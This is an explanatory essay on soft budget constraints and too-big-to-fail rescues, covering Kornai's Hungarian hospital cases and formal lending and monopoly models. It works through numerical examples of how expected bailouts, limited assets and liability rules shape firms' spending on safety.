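# Soft budget constraints, too-big-to-fail protection and safety

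## What a soft budget constraint is

An organisation has a soft budget constraint when it can expect outside support to cover losses it could not otherwise survive. An organisation with a hard budget constraint must shrink or close if its losses persist. The economist János Kornai (1928–2021) coined the terms in the 1970s while studying state enterprises in his native Hungary, and economists have since applied them to banks, hospitals, local governments and private companies. Soft budget constraints matter for safety because the law deters dangerous conduct largely through financial losses, such as fines, damages and lost contracts. Managers who expect someone else to cover those losses may have less reason to fear them.

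In the Hungary that Kornai studied, a state-owned enterprise could lose money year after year and keep operating because a state agency covered its losses. Managers came to count on this, which changed their behavior long before any money arrived. One result, according to Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, was a weaker response to prices. When steel becomes more expensive, a manager who must cover costs from revenue looks for ways to use less of it, while a manager who expects the state to cover losses can keep ordering and has little reason to turn down a doubtful investment. The pattern was not limited to socialism. The British economist Nicholas Kaldor thought that it fitted Britain during and just after the Second World War, as Vahabi (2001) recounts in *The Soft Budget Constraint*.

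The term "budget constraint" comes from the textbook theory of the household. A household that buys two goods, in quantities Q₁ and Q₂ at prices P₁ and P₂, cannot plan to spend more than the sum R that it expects to have, so P₁Q₁ + P₂Q₂ can be at most R. Some theorists treated this as a rule that any rational planner follows. Kornai extended it to firms and treated it as an empirical claim that is true in some economies and false in others. A firm with a hard constraint plans to spend no more than its expected revenue, while a firm with a soft one can also plan to spend whatever money its managers expect others to put in.

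### Why the expectation matters

Since the extra term is an expectation, a rescue does not by itself show that a firm had a soft budget constraint. A rescue, or bailout, is any support that averts financial failure. Kornai (2009), in *The Soft Budget Constraint Syndrome in the Hospital Sector*, complained that people often confuse the two. If a government saves a firm whose managers expected it to fail, they had already planned, spent and taken risks on that expectation, and the rescue came too late to change those decisions. Managers who wrongly expect help, by contrast, behave as if the constraint were soft until the money fails to arrive. An unexpected rescue can still do damage afterwards, because it leads that firm and others like it to expect another. Kornai (2014), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, therefore dates the problem from the point at which rescue becomes built into expectations.

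Softness also comes in degrees. Kornai suggests thinking of it as the probability that decision-makers assign to a rescue. If that probability is p, and a rescue would cover the whole of a loss L, then their expected loss is (1 − p)L. At p = 0.8, a loss of 100 million counts in their decision as a loss of 20 million.

Hungary's hospitals, most of them public, are an example of a soft budget constraint. In 1996 the government made one-off payments totaling 4 billion forints to 38 indebted hospitals. In 2002 it paid 30 hospitals, 16 of which had also been paid in 1996. Kornai counted a hospital as in financial trouble if its overdue debts to suppliers exceeded 3 percent of its annual spending. By that measure, the number of hospitals in trouble fell from 30 at the end of 2001 to 12 at the end of 2003, after the second round of payments. By 2006 it had risen to 53 out of 132. Of 42 hospitals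 that were in trouble in the middle of 2002, none closed until 2007, when five shut or merged with others.

Kornai blames relapses of this kind on directors who counted on the next rescue and overspent. The debt figures cannot show whether he is right, because from 2004 the national insurance fund paid less for treatment above a set volume, and that alone would have pushed some hospitals into debt whatever their directors believed. The years without a single closure are better evidence, because a director who saw other troubled hospitals stay open would have had good grounds for thinking that his own would too.

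### Why rescuers pay, and how

A rescue costs the rescuer money, so managers who expect one must suppose that the rescuer will have a reason to pay. Kornai, Eric Maskin and Gérard Roland list six motives in their survey *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003):

- The rescuer has already put money into the firm and hopes that a little more will bring some of it back. A bank acts on this motive when it renews a loan to a borrower who cannot repay.
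- Officials feel responsible for the firm, rather as parents do for a child. Kornai called this paternalism and put it at the centre of his account of socialist economies.
- Politicians want votes. Patients and staff protest when a hospital is about to close, and opposition parties join them. A former Norwegian health minister, whom Kornai quotes, accused the rival Labour Party of deploring soft budgets while it governed and of attacking the new government over hospital finances as soon as it was out of office.
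- The firm's supervisors would look bad if it failed. Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, describes officials who put fresh public money into a failing state enterprise because closing or selling it would expose their own poor supervision.
- Closure would hurt third parties. Customers lose a service, suppliers lose orders, lenders lose money, and some of them get into difficulty in turn.
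- Officials take bribes, or favours, for arranging the support.

A firm is "too big to fail" in the strict sense only if its closure would harm third parties so much that people expect a government to prevent it. If an official is keeping a firm open to hide a mistake or in return for a bribe, closing it might do little harm to outsiders, and better supervision could end the payments. If closure would seriously harm others, even an honest and well-informed government has a strong case for paying. In practice the motives overlap. Closing a hospital, for example, harms patients and loses votes, so it is hard to tell from outside why a government paid. A threat never to pay has little force if everybody can see that the government will have the same motives when the firm is about to fail. Economists call this a commitment problem, and most formal models of the subject are based on it.

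The support can be fiscal, credit-based or indirect. Fiscal support comes from the public budget as a subsidy, a purchase of shares, or a tax that the state reduces or never collects. Credit support means loans on terms that no profit-seeking lender would offer, including loans that nobody seriously expects the firm to repay. Some of this credit is involuntary. Vahabi's summary of Kornai's work on the 1990s includes unpaid suppliers and unpaid wages among the instruments, and the Russian government and courts tolerated both at that time. With indirect support, the state lets the firm charge more or keeps its competitors out, so the support never appears as a rescue payment. In one of the hospital rescues Kornai lists, for example, the insurance fund corrects the price it pays for treatments. Indirect support is the easiest kind to overlook because its cost is spread among customers.

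Vahabi points out that states give some sectors subsidies and cheap loans from the start, before any loss, because they regard those sectors as strategic. He thinks Kornai concentrated on rescues and paid too little attention to this kind of support. The criticism seems fair, because a firm that receives support in advance every year may never come close to bankruptcy, and a search for rescues would miss it.

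### Private firms and indispensable firms

None of the six motives requires the state to own the firm, and the rescuer need not be a government. Guriev cites research on Japan, where banks kept renewing loans to inefficient companies because they did not want to write the loans off under the central bank's scrutiny. The banks could themselves expect the state to rescue them. A government that rescues others may also be rescued itself. Kornai reports that Italy's central government paid a little over half of the deficits that its regions had run up between 1995 and 1999, largely in health care, so a hospital's losses could pass to the region and then to the central government.

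Ownership still makes some difference. Drawing on mostly American studies, Kornai put the chance of rescue as rather high for public hospitals, modest for private non-profit ones and small for those run for profit, but he insisted that these were guesses. Ownership also determines who absorbs a loss. Guriev notes that in a market economy, a bankruptcy can wipe out private shareholders. The Soviet state owned both the borrowers and the lenders, so it bore every loss, and in its last years its budget deficit rose from nothing to 30 percent of national income. Guriev attributes most of the increase to the failure to end support for defence, energy and agriculture.

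When a private firm can count on rescue even though its shareholders could take the loss, the reason is usually that others cannot do without it. Kornai's for-profit hospitals could force a rescue if they had political friends, or if they were the only hospital in the area or the only one able to provide a certain treatment. An indispensable firm is one whose output nobody can replace in time if it stops. A supermarket chain with tens of thousands of employees can close if its rivals can serve its customers within weeks, but a small hospital cannot close safely if the next one is two hours away. Size also helps, since a large workforce has many votes and a large debtor can bring down its creditors, but a large firm with ready substitutes has a much weaker claim to rescue than a small one with none.

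*The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* (2021) makes a historical argument for the same view, disputing Kornai's explanation of how the phenomenon arose. Soviet-type planners worked by "material balances", matching the sources of each product, in physical quantities, with its uses. If an enterprise disappeared, every enterprise that relied on its output would lack supplies that its own plan required. On this account, the planners could not let an enterprise die merely because it lost money. Paternalism, which was Kornai's explanation, may well have been present too. But if planners had to keep loss-makers going to keep the plan intact, then indispensability was part of the phenomenon from the beginning, and did not enter only with the large banks of market economies.

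Governments can also create indispensable firms. Kornai warned that merging hospitals into large units while calling for financial discipline is self-defeating, because the threat of closure is credible only while another provider could take over. A merger may reduce overheads, but it also removes the alternative provider.

### Saving operations, saving people, waiving penalties

When people say that a government "saved" a firm, they may mean that it kept the firm's work going, protected its owners and managers, or spared it a punishment. These are separate decisions, often made by different authorities.

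The public strictly needs a rescue only to keep the work going. Patients need the hospital to stay open, but they do not need its director or its shareholders. Yet in Hungary, six directors of rescued hospitals stayed in their posts. Kornai called it unacceptable to spend public money while those responsible for the trouble kept their positions and high salaries. He did not oppose all rescues, but thought each case should be weighed on its own, with an inquiry into who was at fault whenever the decision was to pay.

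Guriev argues that governments had learned this lesson by the time of the 2008 financial crisis, when they dismissed chief executives and wiped out shareholders as part of rescues. He even suggests that the concept of the soft budget constraint became "a victim of its own success". His account is too generous to the rescues of those years as a whole, since the United States Treasury put capital into hundreds of banks and left their existing shareholders in place. But it is a fair description of some of them, and those are enough to show that a government can save a firm's operations without saving its owners and managers.

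Waiving a penalty is a different matter, because the firm need not be short of money. A regulator may reduce a fine, a prosecutor may drop a charge, or a ministry may keep buying from a company that its own rules would exclude. The authority may hold back because the penalty would interrupt a service or take money away from repairs.

Penalties can also fail without anyone waiving them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy organisation, described this problem in a paper on environmental taxes in countries that were leaving central planning. State enterprises had no need to fear bankruptcy, so they could pay pollution fines and charges without regard to the cost. This soft budget constraint meant that a fine could be paid and still not deter pollution. In many cases, enterprises could also negotiate their way out of the requirements. An observer would have to look beyond the size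 of the fines to see the first problem and beyond subsidies to see the second.

A planned economy is an extreme case because the state that collected the fine also covered the loss. Private companies have shareholders who can lose their investment and executives who can lose their jobs or go to prison, so the OECD's description does not automatically apply to an electricity company or an aircraft manufacturer in a market economy. The claim to test there is that firms a government cannot let fail face weak penalties for safety lapses. For this to be true, the penalties on such firms would have to be smaller, slower or rarer than those on firms that rivals could replace, or they would have to fall on people who don't decide how much to spend on preventing accidents.

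## Why governments break the promise not to rescue

A government can easily promise never to rescue a firm while the firm is healthy. The promise is harder to keep when the firm is failing and the government has to let it close, and many authorities then rescue it. *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) cites Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker's sample of 104 failing banks, of which 73 were rescued and 31 were liquidated. Economists have modelled how managers anticipate a rescue and act on it, which helps explain why a stern warning is seldom enough to change what managers expect.

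### Why a lender finishes a bad project

The standard model, from *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995), has a bank and an entrepreneur. *Theories of the soft budget-constraint* (Maskin, 1996) gives a shorter version. Fast projects need 1 unit of capital, finish in one period and return more than 1. Slow projects need 1 unit in each of two periods and return nothing until they are complete. The entrepreneur has no money but knows whether his project is fast or slow. The bank finds out only after it has lent the first unit.

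The bank can claim everything the project visibly earns, so the entrepreneur works for private benefits, such as a better reputation or money he can divert. He gains if he completes the project and loses if it stops halfway. An entrepreneur with a slow project will therefore apply for a loan only if he expects the bank to keep funding it until it is finished.

Suppose a slow project needs two loans of 1 and returns 1.5 after the bank's supervision costs. A bank that recognised the project as slow at the start would refuse it, but the bank finds out only after making the first loan. If it stops then, it loses 1. If it makes the second loan and collects 1.5, it loses only 0.5, so it lends. The same is true of any slow project that returns between 1 and 2: the bank will make the second loan, although no lender would have agreed to both in advance. Entrepreneurs with slow projects can work this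 out too, so they apply.

A written promise never to lend the second unit would not help much. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that the two sides can renegotiate any such promise, which seems realistic. Halfway through, the bank would be 0.5 better off if it tore up the contract, the entrepreneur would be better off too, and nobody else has a right to enforce it. Similarly, they consider in a footnote sending people who bring in poor projects to jail, and observe that the threat may not be credible if the project needs those people to finish it. A prosecutor would face the same difficulty with managers who run a service the public cannot do without.

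### Why two lenders can refuse

If the capital is divided between two banks, Bank A has nothing left after lending the first unit, so Bank B would have to supply the second. Bank B cannot see how carefully Bank A has supervised the project.

Suppose a completed slow project pays 4 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Supervision that gives it a probability *a* of success costs the supervising bank (8/3)*a*². A single bank would choose *a* = 0.75, because any further supervision would cost more than it added to the expected payoff. The bank would expect to receive 3 and would spend 1.5 on supervision, leaving the 1.5 used in the earlier example.

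With two banks, B wants its unit back on average. If B believes the chance of success is 0.75, it will ask for 1.33 out of the 4. A then keeps only 2.67, so it supervises less and the chance of success falls to 0.5. B can foresee this and would need 2 instead, but that would lower the chance to 0.375. B would then need 2.67, which would lower the chance to 0.25. At 0.25 B would need the whole 4, and A would have no reason to supervise. No repayment satisfies both banks, so B does not lend and the project stops halfway. Entrepreneurs with slow projects know this and never apply.

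With other figures, Bank A would supervise less but not stop entirely. Dewatripont and Maskin show that dividing the credit between two banks changes the outcome only when the completed project returns more than 1 under a single bank and less than 1 under two. If it returns more than 1 either way, Bank B lends and the budget constraint stays soft. When the division works, Bank A does not have to resist lending more, because the money belongs to another lender that would lose by lending it.

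Splitting the funding among several backers can also help because a larger group finds it harder to agree on new terms. But this depends on who has to agree. In a model by the economist David Li, which Maskin summarises, the bank would lose money by finishing the project, but either the bank or the entrepreneur can insist on continuing. The project continues because paying the entrepreneur to give it up would cost the bank more than it would save. A project with several backers who can each commit the others' money may therefore have a softer budget constraint than a project with only one.

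A national government is more like the single bank. Dewatripont and Maskin describe the centre of a planned economy as too liquid, since it can print the money to finish a project. Lenders with less money have to consider what else they could do with it. If the second unit could earn 1.6 elsewhere, a bank would not put it into a project that returns 1.5. Maskin and Xu describe models that extend this reasoning to public money. Local governments that compete to attract investment need their funds for roads and power lines, so they give up more by funding a rescue than a central government would. But this discipline lasts only while no richer government backs them, and Italy's central government backed its regions when they overspent on hospitals.

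### A monopoly that gains by staying weak

The entrepreneur in that model has a poor project from the beginning, whereas the firm in Segal's *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint* (1998) could be profitable but may prefer not to be. The firm is a monopoly whose profits capture only part of the benefit society gets from its output. A government that cares about the rest will subsidise the firm if production would otherwise stop. This is the closest the theory comes to describing an indispensable firm.

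In the simplified version that Maskin and Xu give, the monopoly can make an investment that lowers its costs. The investment is free, so that nothing except the prospect of a subsidy can put the firm off. Write π* for its profit if it invests and π** for its profit if it does not, where π** is negative. S** is the value to society of continued production without the investment, and λ is the share of that value that the firm can obtain as a subsidy when it bargains with the government. The firm does better by not investing if

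π** + λS** > π*.

Suppose the firm would earn 10 if it invested and lose 20 if it did not. Continued production is worth 80 to society, and the firm can bargain for half of that as a subsidy. Without the investment it ends up with −20 + 40 = 20, more than the 10 it would earn by investing. Of the 40 that taxpayers pay, 30 makes up for savings the firm chose not to make, and only 10 is a gain to the firm. The taxes that pay for the subsidy also do damage. Segal calculates that the total loss to society can be many times the ordinary loss from monopoly, which arises because customers buy less when the price is too high.

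The firm is more tempted to hold back the larger S** is, the loss society would suffer if production stopped. If other suppliers could quickly replace half of the output, S** would fall to 40 and the subsidy to 20. The firm would then get nothing by holding back, so it would invest. With these figures, holding back is worthwhile only if S** exceeds 60. The inequality does not include the number of employees, though a government that cared about jobs would count them as part of S**.

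The result also depends on who receives the subsidy. If the government paid only the 20 needed to cover the loss, the owners would end up with nothing and would prefer to invest and earn 10. They would also prefer to invest if the government kept the plant running but wiped them out, as some governments did with bank owners in 2008. So the model does not fit every rescue, and it seems doubtful that many companies plan their own distress. But a rescue that only covers losses can still do harm where cutting costs is hard work for managers. Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland model state enterprises whose managers reorganise only if the alternative is bankruptcy.

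Governments often cap monopoly prices, and Segal finds that committing the firm to a price ceiling can soften its budget constraint. A likely reason is that a lower price reduces what the firm would earn by investing and increases what customers would lose if it stopped operating.

*Private Profits and Public Business*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes a related problem in government dealings with private firms. The government's threats and promises often lose credibility once a project is under way or the threatened event has happened. If neither side can then deal with anyone else, each can exploit the other. A company that has built a plant for a single public customer may be unable to sell the plant to anyone else, which is one reason λ would normally be well below 1.

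### What happens with many firms

Holding out for a subsidy stops working if the industry has plenty of firms. Suppose that society needs two of them and that twelve exist. As long as no more than two invest, each of those earns at least 10, and if two or more invest, the government has the output it wants and pays no subsidy. If fewer than two invested because the rest were waiting for a subsidy, more than ten firms would be holding back, and each would have less than a one-in-ten chance of getting it. Even if the firm that got the subsidy ended up with 20, as the monopoly did, the expected gain from waiting would be below 2. Any of the waiting firms would do better to invest and take the certain 10, so the waiting cannot last.

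The government makes no threat in this example. It would still pay if it had to, but it never has to. Society needs only two of the twelve firms, and the other ten each spend money on their own premises, equipment and management. Segal finds that competition can harden budget constraints in industries where free entry produces too many firms. The waste may be trivial for bakeries, but competition is most expensive in the industries where indispensable firms are most common. A second water company, for example, would need a second set of pipes.

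### When closure harms everyone else

A profit-seeking bank decides whether to finish a slow project by comparing what it still has to spend with what it will get back. A government also considers the effects on other people. Maskin and Xu replace the bank in the lending model with a government that cares about jobs and the rest of society, and they conclude that it will finish even more slow projects than the bank would.

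Suppose a bank has spent 1 on a project that would return only 0.6 if someone spent another 1 on it. The bank would stop there and lose the first unit. But if stopping would also cost customers, suppliers and workers 0.7, a government would continue the project, because spending another 1 would return 0.6 and avoid harm of 0.7. Dividing the credit among private banks does not prevent this rescue, because the government is willing to pay even after every bank has refused.

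In a model of "too big to fail", a rescue is worthwhile when the return plus the harm avoided exceeds the money still needed. A larger firm does more harm when it closes but also costs more to rescue, so size alone does not determine whether a rescue is worthwhile. Much of the harm arises only after the firm is established. Before a hospital opens, for example, patients go to another one, but ten years later that hospital may have closed its ward, leaving them no alternative. A government can therefore sincerely intend not to rescue a firm when it starts and change its mind later.

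The government may even be right to change its mind. In the example, closure would save 1 and cost 1.3. Maskin and Xu cite work by the economist Jiahua Che, who argues that paying to keep a loss-making firm open can be beneficial for this reason. But the project should never have started, since it cost 2 and returned 0.6, and its owner would not have started it if they had expected to bear the loss. Even a rescue that is justified at the time can therefore encourage bad projects, because owners start them expecting to be rescued.

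Even replaceable firms gain protection if they fail together, which Janet Mitchell calls "too many to fail". When a bank closes, its knowledge of its borrowers is lost, and if many close at once, the damage may exceed the cost of keeping them open. A troubled bank may therefore keep renewing bad loans, expecting other banks to do the same and the government to rescue them all. Twelve suppliers therefore discipline one another only if they do not all skip the same investment and fail at the same time.

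### Why a tougher announcement is not enough

In all of these models, managers consider what the government will want to do when a firm is failing, so an announcement that does not change the government's future choices gives them no reason to expect anything different. Maskin and Xu infer that the problem will persist under any reform that keeps a centralised financial system, even if state firms have to compete for customers.

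Attempts to impose discipline can also backfire. In a model by Enrico Perotti, the authorities tighten bank credit to discipline firms. Managers expect that the government will not tolerate mass insolvency, so instead of reorganising they sell on credit to customers who cannot pay. Once enough firms are in trouble, even those that could have reformed prefer to wait for a collective rescue. In a model by other economists, managers of insolvent banks respond to the threat of dismissal by hiding losses and renewing bad loans, which softens the borrowers' budget constraints too.

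A government that deals with hundreds of firms might instead hope to build a reputation for toughness. Closing one firm may be worth the damage, because the others will learn not to expect a rescue. Maskin concedes that the models assume such a reputation fails to develop, without explaining why. This gap probably matters more for hospitals or small banks than for a country's only supplier of something essential, because closing that supplier would end the whole service and there would be no other firms to learn from it.

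Some economists recommend "creative ambiguity", meaning that the central bank would choose at random which failing banks to rescue. This lowers the probability of rescue that managers expect. It works only if the government would let a bank close when it was not chosen, which is the same decision the government could not make before.

Unlike a promise, a change in institutions alters whether the government will want to rescue a failing organisation, or whether it has the power to. The change might make closure less harmful, for example by keeping a second supplier ready, or give control of the money to someone with no interest in paying.

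### Good projects that pay late

A believable refusal also has drawbacks. Dewatripont and Maskin add a third kind of project, which takes two periods like the poor one but returns much more than it costs. Capable entrepreneurs can choose between this project and a fast, moderately profitable one. After the first period, a lender cannot tell a very good slow project from a poor one.

Suppose that lenders are small and believe that most unfinished projects are poor. They refuse to lend more to them, so capable entrepreneurs choose fast projects over slow ones. Any unfinished project is then likely to be poor, as the lenders believed. Nobody has a reason to behave differently, however few poor entrepreneurs there are.

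The loss can be large. Suppose nine in ten entrepreneurs are capable, a fast project returns 1.5 on an outlay of 1, and a very good slow one returns 4 on an outlay of 2. If every project is fast, the gain is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 per entrepreneur. If large lenders funded everyone for two periods and the poor projects returned nothing, the gain would be 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6. The model also allows this outcome, in which large lenders fund some bad projects for the sake of the good ones. Dewatripont and Maskin suggested that American and British finance resembled the short-term outcome and German and Japanese finance the long-term one. They called the model highly stylised, and the comparison illustrates the model more than it tests it.

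Other work favours the hard constraint, even for risky and innovative projects. Qian and Chenggang Xu argue that planned economies innovated badly because they could not stop weak projects once they had begun, so committees had to pick winners in advance. They say this worked tolerably in aerospace, where engineers understood the physics beforehand, but badly in computing, where they did not. The two arguments differ over what a lender learns halfway through. The power to stop projects is valuable if early results separate good projects from bad ones, but if the two still look the same, a lender who stops every unfinished project will stop good ones too.

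None of these papers discusses safety, but some safety spending closely resembles the slow project. A company that raises a flood wall or replaces old pipes spends the money now and benefits over decades by avoiding accidents. Halfway through construction, no one can tell whether a wall will ever prevent a disaster, so a lender who wants quick results has reason to cut the funding either way. If that is right, hardening a firm's budget constraint could reduce this kind of spending, even while it gives the owners more reason to fear having to pay for an accident.

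The comparison is imperfect because a patient lender in the model eventually collects the return on a good slow project, whereas much of the return on a flood wall goes to the people who live behind it. The company receives that return only if it would have had to pay for the flood. Patient finance would therefore fund too little protection unless someone also made the company liable or ordered it to build. Price regulation can weaken the incentive further. *Private Profits and Public Business* points out that once a regulator has set a firm's revenue, shareholders earn nothing extra from beneficial investments that the rate schedule left out. A utility that discovers a better safety measure the year after its review may have to wait until the next review to be paid for it.

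## How an expected rescue changes spending on safety

The models of rescue deal with profits and costs, and most safety spending brings in no revenue. A firm can still weigh it against the accidents it would prevent. Let x be what the firm spends on care, meaning the money and effort that go into preventing accidents. Let p(x) be the chance of an accident at that level of care, and B the loss that the firm itself would bear. A firm that wants the lowest total cost chooses x to minimise

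x + p(x)B.

The calculation for society is the same as for the firm, except that it uses the full harm H instead of the firm's own loss B. In both cases, it is worth spending more on safety until the last million spent reduces the expected loss by only a million. If B is smaller than H, the firm stops spending too early.

Suppose an accident at a company's plant would do 10 billion of harm, and spending 40 million a year on inspections and backup equipment would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. This would save society 1 percent of 10 billion, or 100 million a year, so the measure is worth buying. But the company has assets of only 3 billion and cannot lose more than that. The measure would save it 30 million a year, so it does not spend the 40 million. If the owners expect a rescue, in which the government compensates the victims, keeps the plant running and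 limits the owners' loss to 1 billion, the measure would save them only 10 million a year.

The company turns the measure down either way, so the expected rescue makes no difference to safety here. It does change the decision on measures that cost between 10 and 30 million a year. At 20 million, for example, owners would buy the measure only if they expected no rescue. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

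### Firms too poor to pay for the harm

Even without an expected rescue, a firm can have too little reason to take care if it is "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay for the full harm it might cause. In the standard analysis, *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell observed that such a firm treats any liability above its assets as a penalty equal to its assets. His example is an electricity company with 100 million dollars deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for every accident it causes, a firm with very few assets takes no care. Above a certain level of assets, care rises as the firm has more to lose.

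The shortfall is smaller under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took less care than the law required. Suppose the law requires the 40 million measure. A company that skips it faces a 2 percent chance of losing 3 billion, an expected loss of 60 million a year. If the company buys the measure, it spends 40 million and owes nothing after an accident, so it buys. But if the owners expect a rescue to limit their loss to 1 billion, their expected loss is only 20 million and they skip the measure, so here the rescue does change the decision. The rule also depends on a court being able to tell afterwards how much care was enough.

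Shavell's firms also engage in too much dangerous activity. Even with the measure, running the plant costs society 140 million, made up of 40 million in care and 100 million in expected harm. The company's cheapest option is to skip the measure and face an expected loss of 60 million, so under strict liability it would run a plant that earned 80 million a year before these costs. Owners who expected a rescue would run even a plant that earned 30 million.

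Insurance could restore some of the missing incentive, but a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy it. At a 2 percent chance of an accident, a fair premium for full cover of the 10 billion would be 200 million a year, and 140 million of that would pay for harm the company would never have paid for itself. If the company expected the rescue, that part of the premium would rise to 180 million. Buying less protection or insurance because one expects emergency help from the state is called charity hazard, and Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that governments often provide this implicit cover for free.

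Trout also reports the economist Randolph Beard's objection to Shavell's result. Victims cannot collect money that a failing firm has already spent on care, so in effect they pay part of the cost of that care. This could even lead a poor firm to take too much care. But the effect is tiny for rare accidents. At a 1 percent chance of failure, it lowers the firm's cost for the 40 million measure by 0.4 million.

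How much of the shortfall is due to the rescue depends on the size of the accident. The table varies the harm for the same company and the same cut in the chance of an accident, from 2 percent to 1 percent. It assumes that the government steps in only if the company would otherwise fail.

| Harm done by the accident | Yearly saving to society | Yearly saving to a company with 3 billion | Yearly saving to owners who expect a rescue | Part of the shortfall due to the rescue |
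|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million | no shortfall |
| 3 billion | 30 million | 30 million | 10 million | all of it |
| 10 billion | 100 million | 30 million | 10 million | 22 percent |
| 100 billion | 1,000 million | 30 million | 10 million | 2 percent |

An expected rescue therefore reduces safety spending most, relative to the other causes, when an accident costs about as much as the company is worth. If a catastrophe would cost thirty times that much, the company's limited assets already remove nearly all of its financial reason to prevent it, even without a rescue.

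### Owners, lenders and future profits

Whether a rescue lowers B depends on whom it protects. If the government keeps the plant running but cancels the owners' shares, they lose their 3 billion as they would without a rescue, and the measure is again worth 30 million to them. Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2016), in *Government Guarantees, Transparency, and Bank Risk-taking*, reach the same result for banks. In their model, a rescue that leaves something to shareholders or managers always makes them less careful, because it insures the people who control the risk. This effect grows with the probability of rescue and with the amount they would keep. If the company's owners would keep 2 billion and put the chance of rescue at one half, they expect to lose 2 billion in an accident, and the measure saves them 20 million. Cordella and colleagues think the model could apply to some extent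 outside banking, since large companies can also be hard for investors to judge.

Trout summarises work by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, who point out that the owners of a failed company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If those profits are worth a further 2 billion, the measure saves the owners 1 percent of 5 billion, or 50 million, and they buy it. If they expect a rescue that leaves them in charge with a loss of 1 billion, the measure saves them only 10 million, and they don't buy it. In this version of the example, the company that nobody would rescue runs the safer plant.

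Cancelling the shares may not be enough if the company has borrowed. Suppose that lenders supplied 2 billion of the 3 billion and would get nothing back after an accident. The measure lowers their expected loss by 20 million a year, so if they can see how the company runs the plant, they can charge that much less interest when it buys the measure. The owners also save 10 million on their own 1 billion, so the measure is again worth 30 million to them. But lenders who expect the government to repay them have no reason to charge less. The measure then saves the owners only 10 million, even if they are certain to lose all their shares.

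Lenders seem to charge for such risks when they would bear them. In *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) studied a 2008 American court ruling that exposed some firms' creditors to clean-up costs, and found that bond prices fell and interest margins on loans widened.

A guarantee for lenders can also make a company more careful. If lenders cannot see how careful a company is, they charge it for the risk they expect, whatever it actually does. A guarantee lowers their rate, so the company makes more profit if it succeeds and has more to lose if it fails. In a numerical example by Cordella and colleagues, a full guarantee makes a bank less careful only if more than 38.5 percent of its debt is held by lenders who can see the risk and set their rates accordingly. With the same figures, the guarantee would lower the bank's chance of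 success from 70 to 61.5 percent if every lender could do this, and raise it from about 54 to 61.5 percent if none could.

This good effect disappears if the bank can choose how much to borrow. Because its debt is guaranteed, it gains less from holding capital, so it borrows more and its owners have less to lose. Cordella and colleagues find that the bank then takes less care regardless of what its lenders can see, unless capital rules limit its borrowing.

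### Fines that someone else pays

A fine deters owners only to the extent that they pay it. If a company recovers 80 million of a 100 million fine by raising its prices, the owners bear 20 million. A company with competitors cannot easily do this, because rivals that were not fined would take its customers. An unregulated monopoly cannot easily do it either, because it already charges the most profitable price, and a fixed fine does not change which price that is.

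A monopoly is most likely to pass fines on to its customers when a regulator holds its prices below what customers would pay. The regulator can refuse to count fines as a cost when it sets prices. But if the fines leave the company short of money for repairs, the regulator may have to allow higher prices later to fund the repairs, and customers will then have paid part of the fine.

Trout argues that liability matters less for accidents that injure a firm's own customers, because customers who know about the danger pay less or buy elsewhere. An indispensable firm has no rivals for its customers to switch to, so this loss also drops out of B.

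A fine on a state-owned firm may cost its owner nothing. When a wholly state-owned company pays 100 million to the treasury, the treasury either receives 100 million less in dividends or pays 100 million more in subsidy. If the state owns 60 percent, private shareholders lose 40 million and the state has a net gain of 40 million. A fine can still hurt the managers of a state company if the ministry doesn't cover the loss, though they may then cut maintenance to make up for it.

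Compensation to victims is different because the money leaves the state. A government that owns the plant and would compensate everyone harmed would bear the full 10 billion, so the 40 million measure is worth 100 million a year to it. This could make a state-owned firm safer than a private one, but the ministry that sets the firm's budget may answer for this year's spending, while a later government pays for the accident.

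### Support that pays for safety

Support can make a firm safer because care costs money. If losses have reduced the company's assets from 3 billion to 500 million, the measure saves the company only 5 million a year, and the company may be unable to borrow for safety measures it wants. In Evans and Gilpatric's analysis, a firm whose main risk of failure is poor trading takes even less care than its limited assets would predict, because spending on care makes failure more likely.

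American data on pollution fit this account. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that firms had more spills when their cash flow was low, and Bellon and Boualam (2024), in *Pollution-Shifting vs. Downscaling*, found that oil and gas firms polluted more intensively as their finances worsened. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, found that among about 350 firms that went bankrupt, the rate of discharges above the legal limit rose by 50 percent as bankruptcy approached. Compliance recovered after the firms filed for bankruptcy, so ending this kind of neglect does not necessarily require a government rescue.

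The effect of support also depends on what it pays for. If a regulator lets the company recover 90 percent of the cost of the measure from customers, the owners pay 4 million a year for it. That is less than the 10 million it saves them even if they expect a rescue, so they would buy it. Neither a promise to cover accident losses nor a general subsidy that the company could spend on something else would have this effect. However, paying for safety this way also gives the owners little reason to keep the cost down, and they may ask for measures that do little good.

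Managers make a different calculation from owners, since they never pay for the accident themselves. Suppose a chief executive expects to stay for five years on a bonus of 0.1 percent of annual profit. Over that time, the measure would cost her 200,000 in lost bonuses and cut the chance of an accident from 9.6 to 4.9 percent. She would approve it if avoiding the personal consequences of an accident were worth more than about 4.2 million to her. It might well be worth that much to someone who expected to go to prison, whatever happened to the company. Shavell similarly argues that criminal penalties can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by damages.

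This protection is weaker than it looks. An accident caused by today's neglect may not happen until after the executive has left, and Trout cites research showing that short tenures are badly suited to managing rare disasters. A government may also hesitate to remove or prosecute people it needs to run the plant, a problem Dewatripont and Maskin noted with the threat of jail. Fear of punishment can even lead managers to hide a fault if fixing it would mean admitting it.

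### Protection from dangers the firm cannot control

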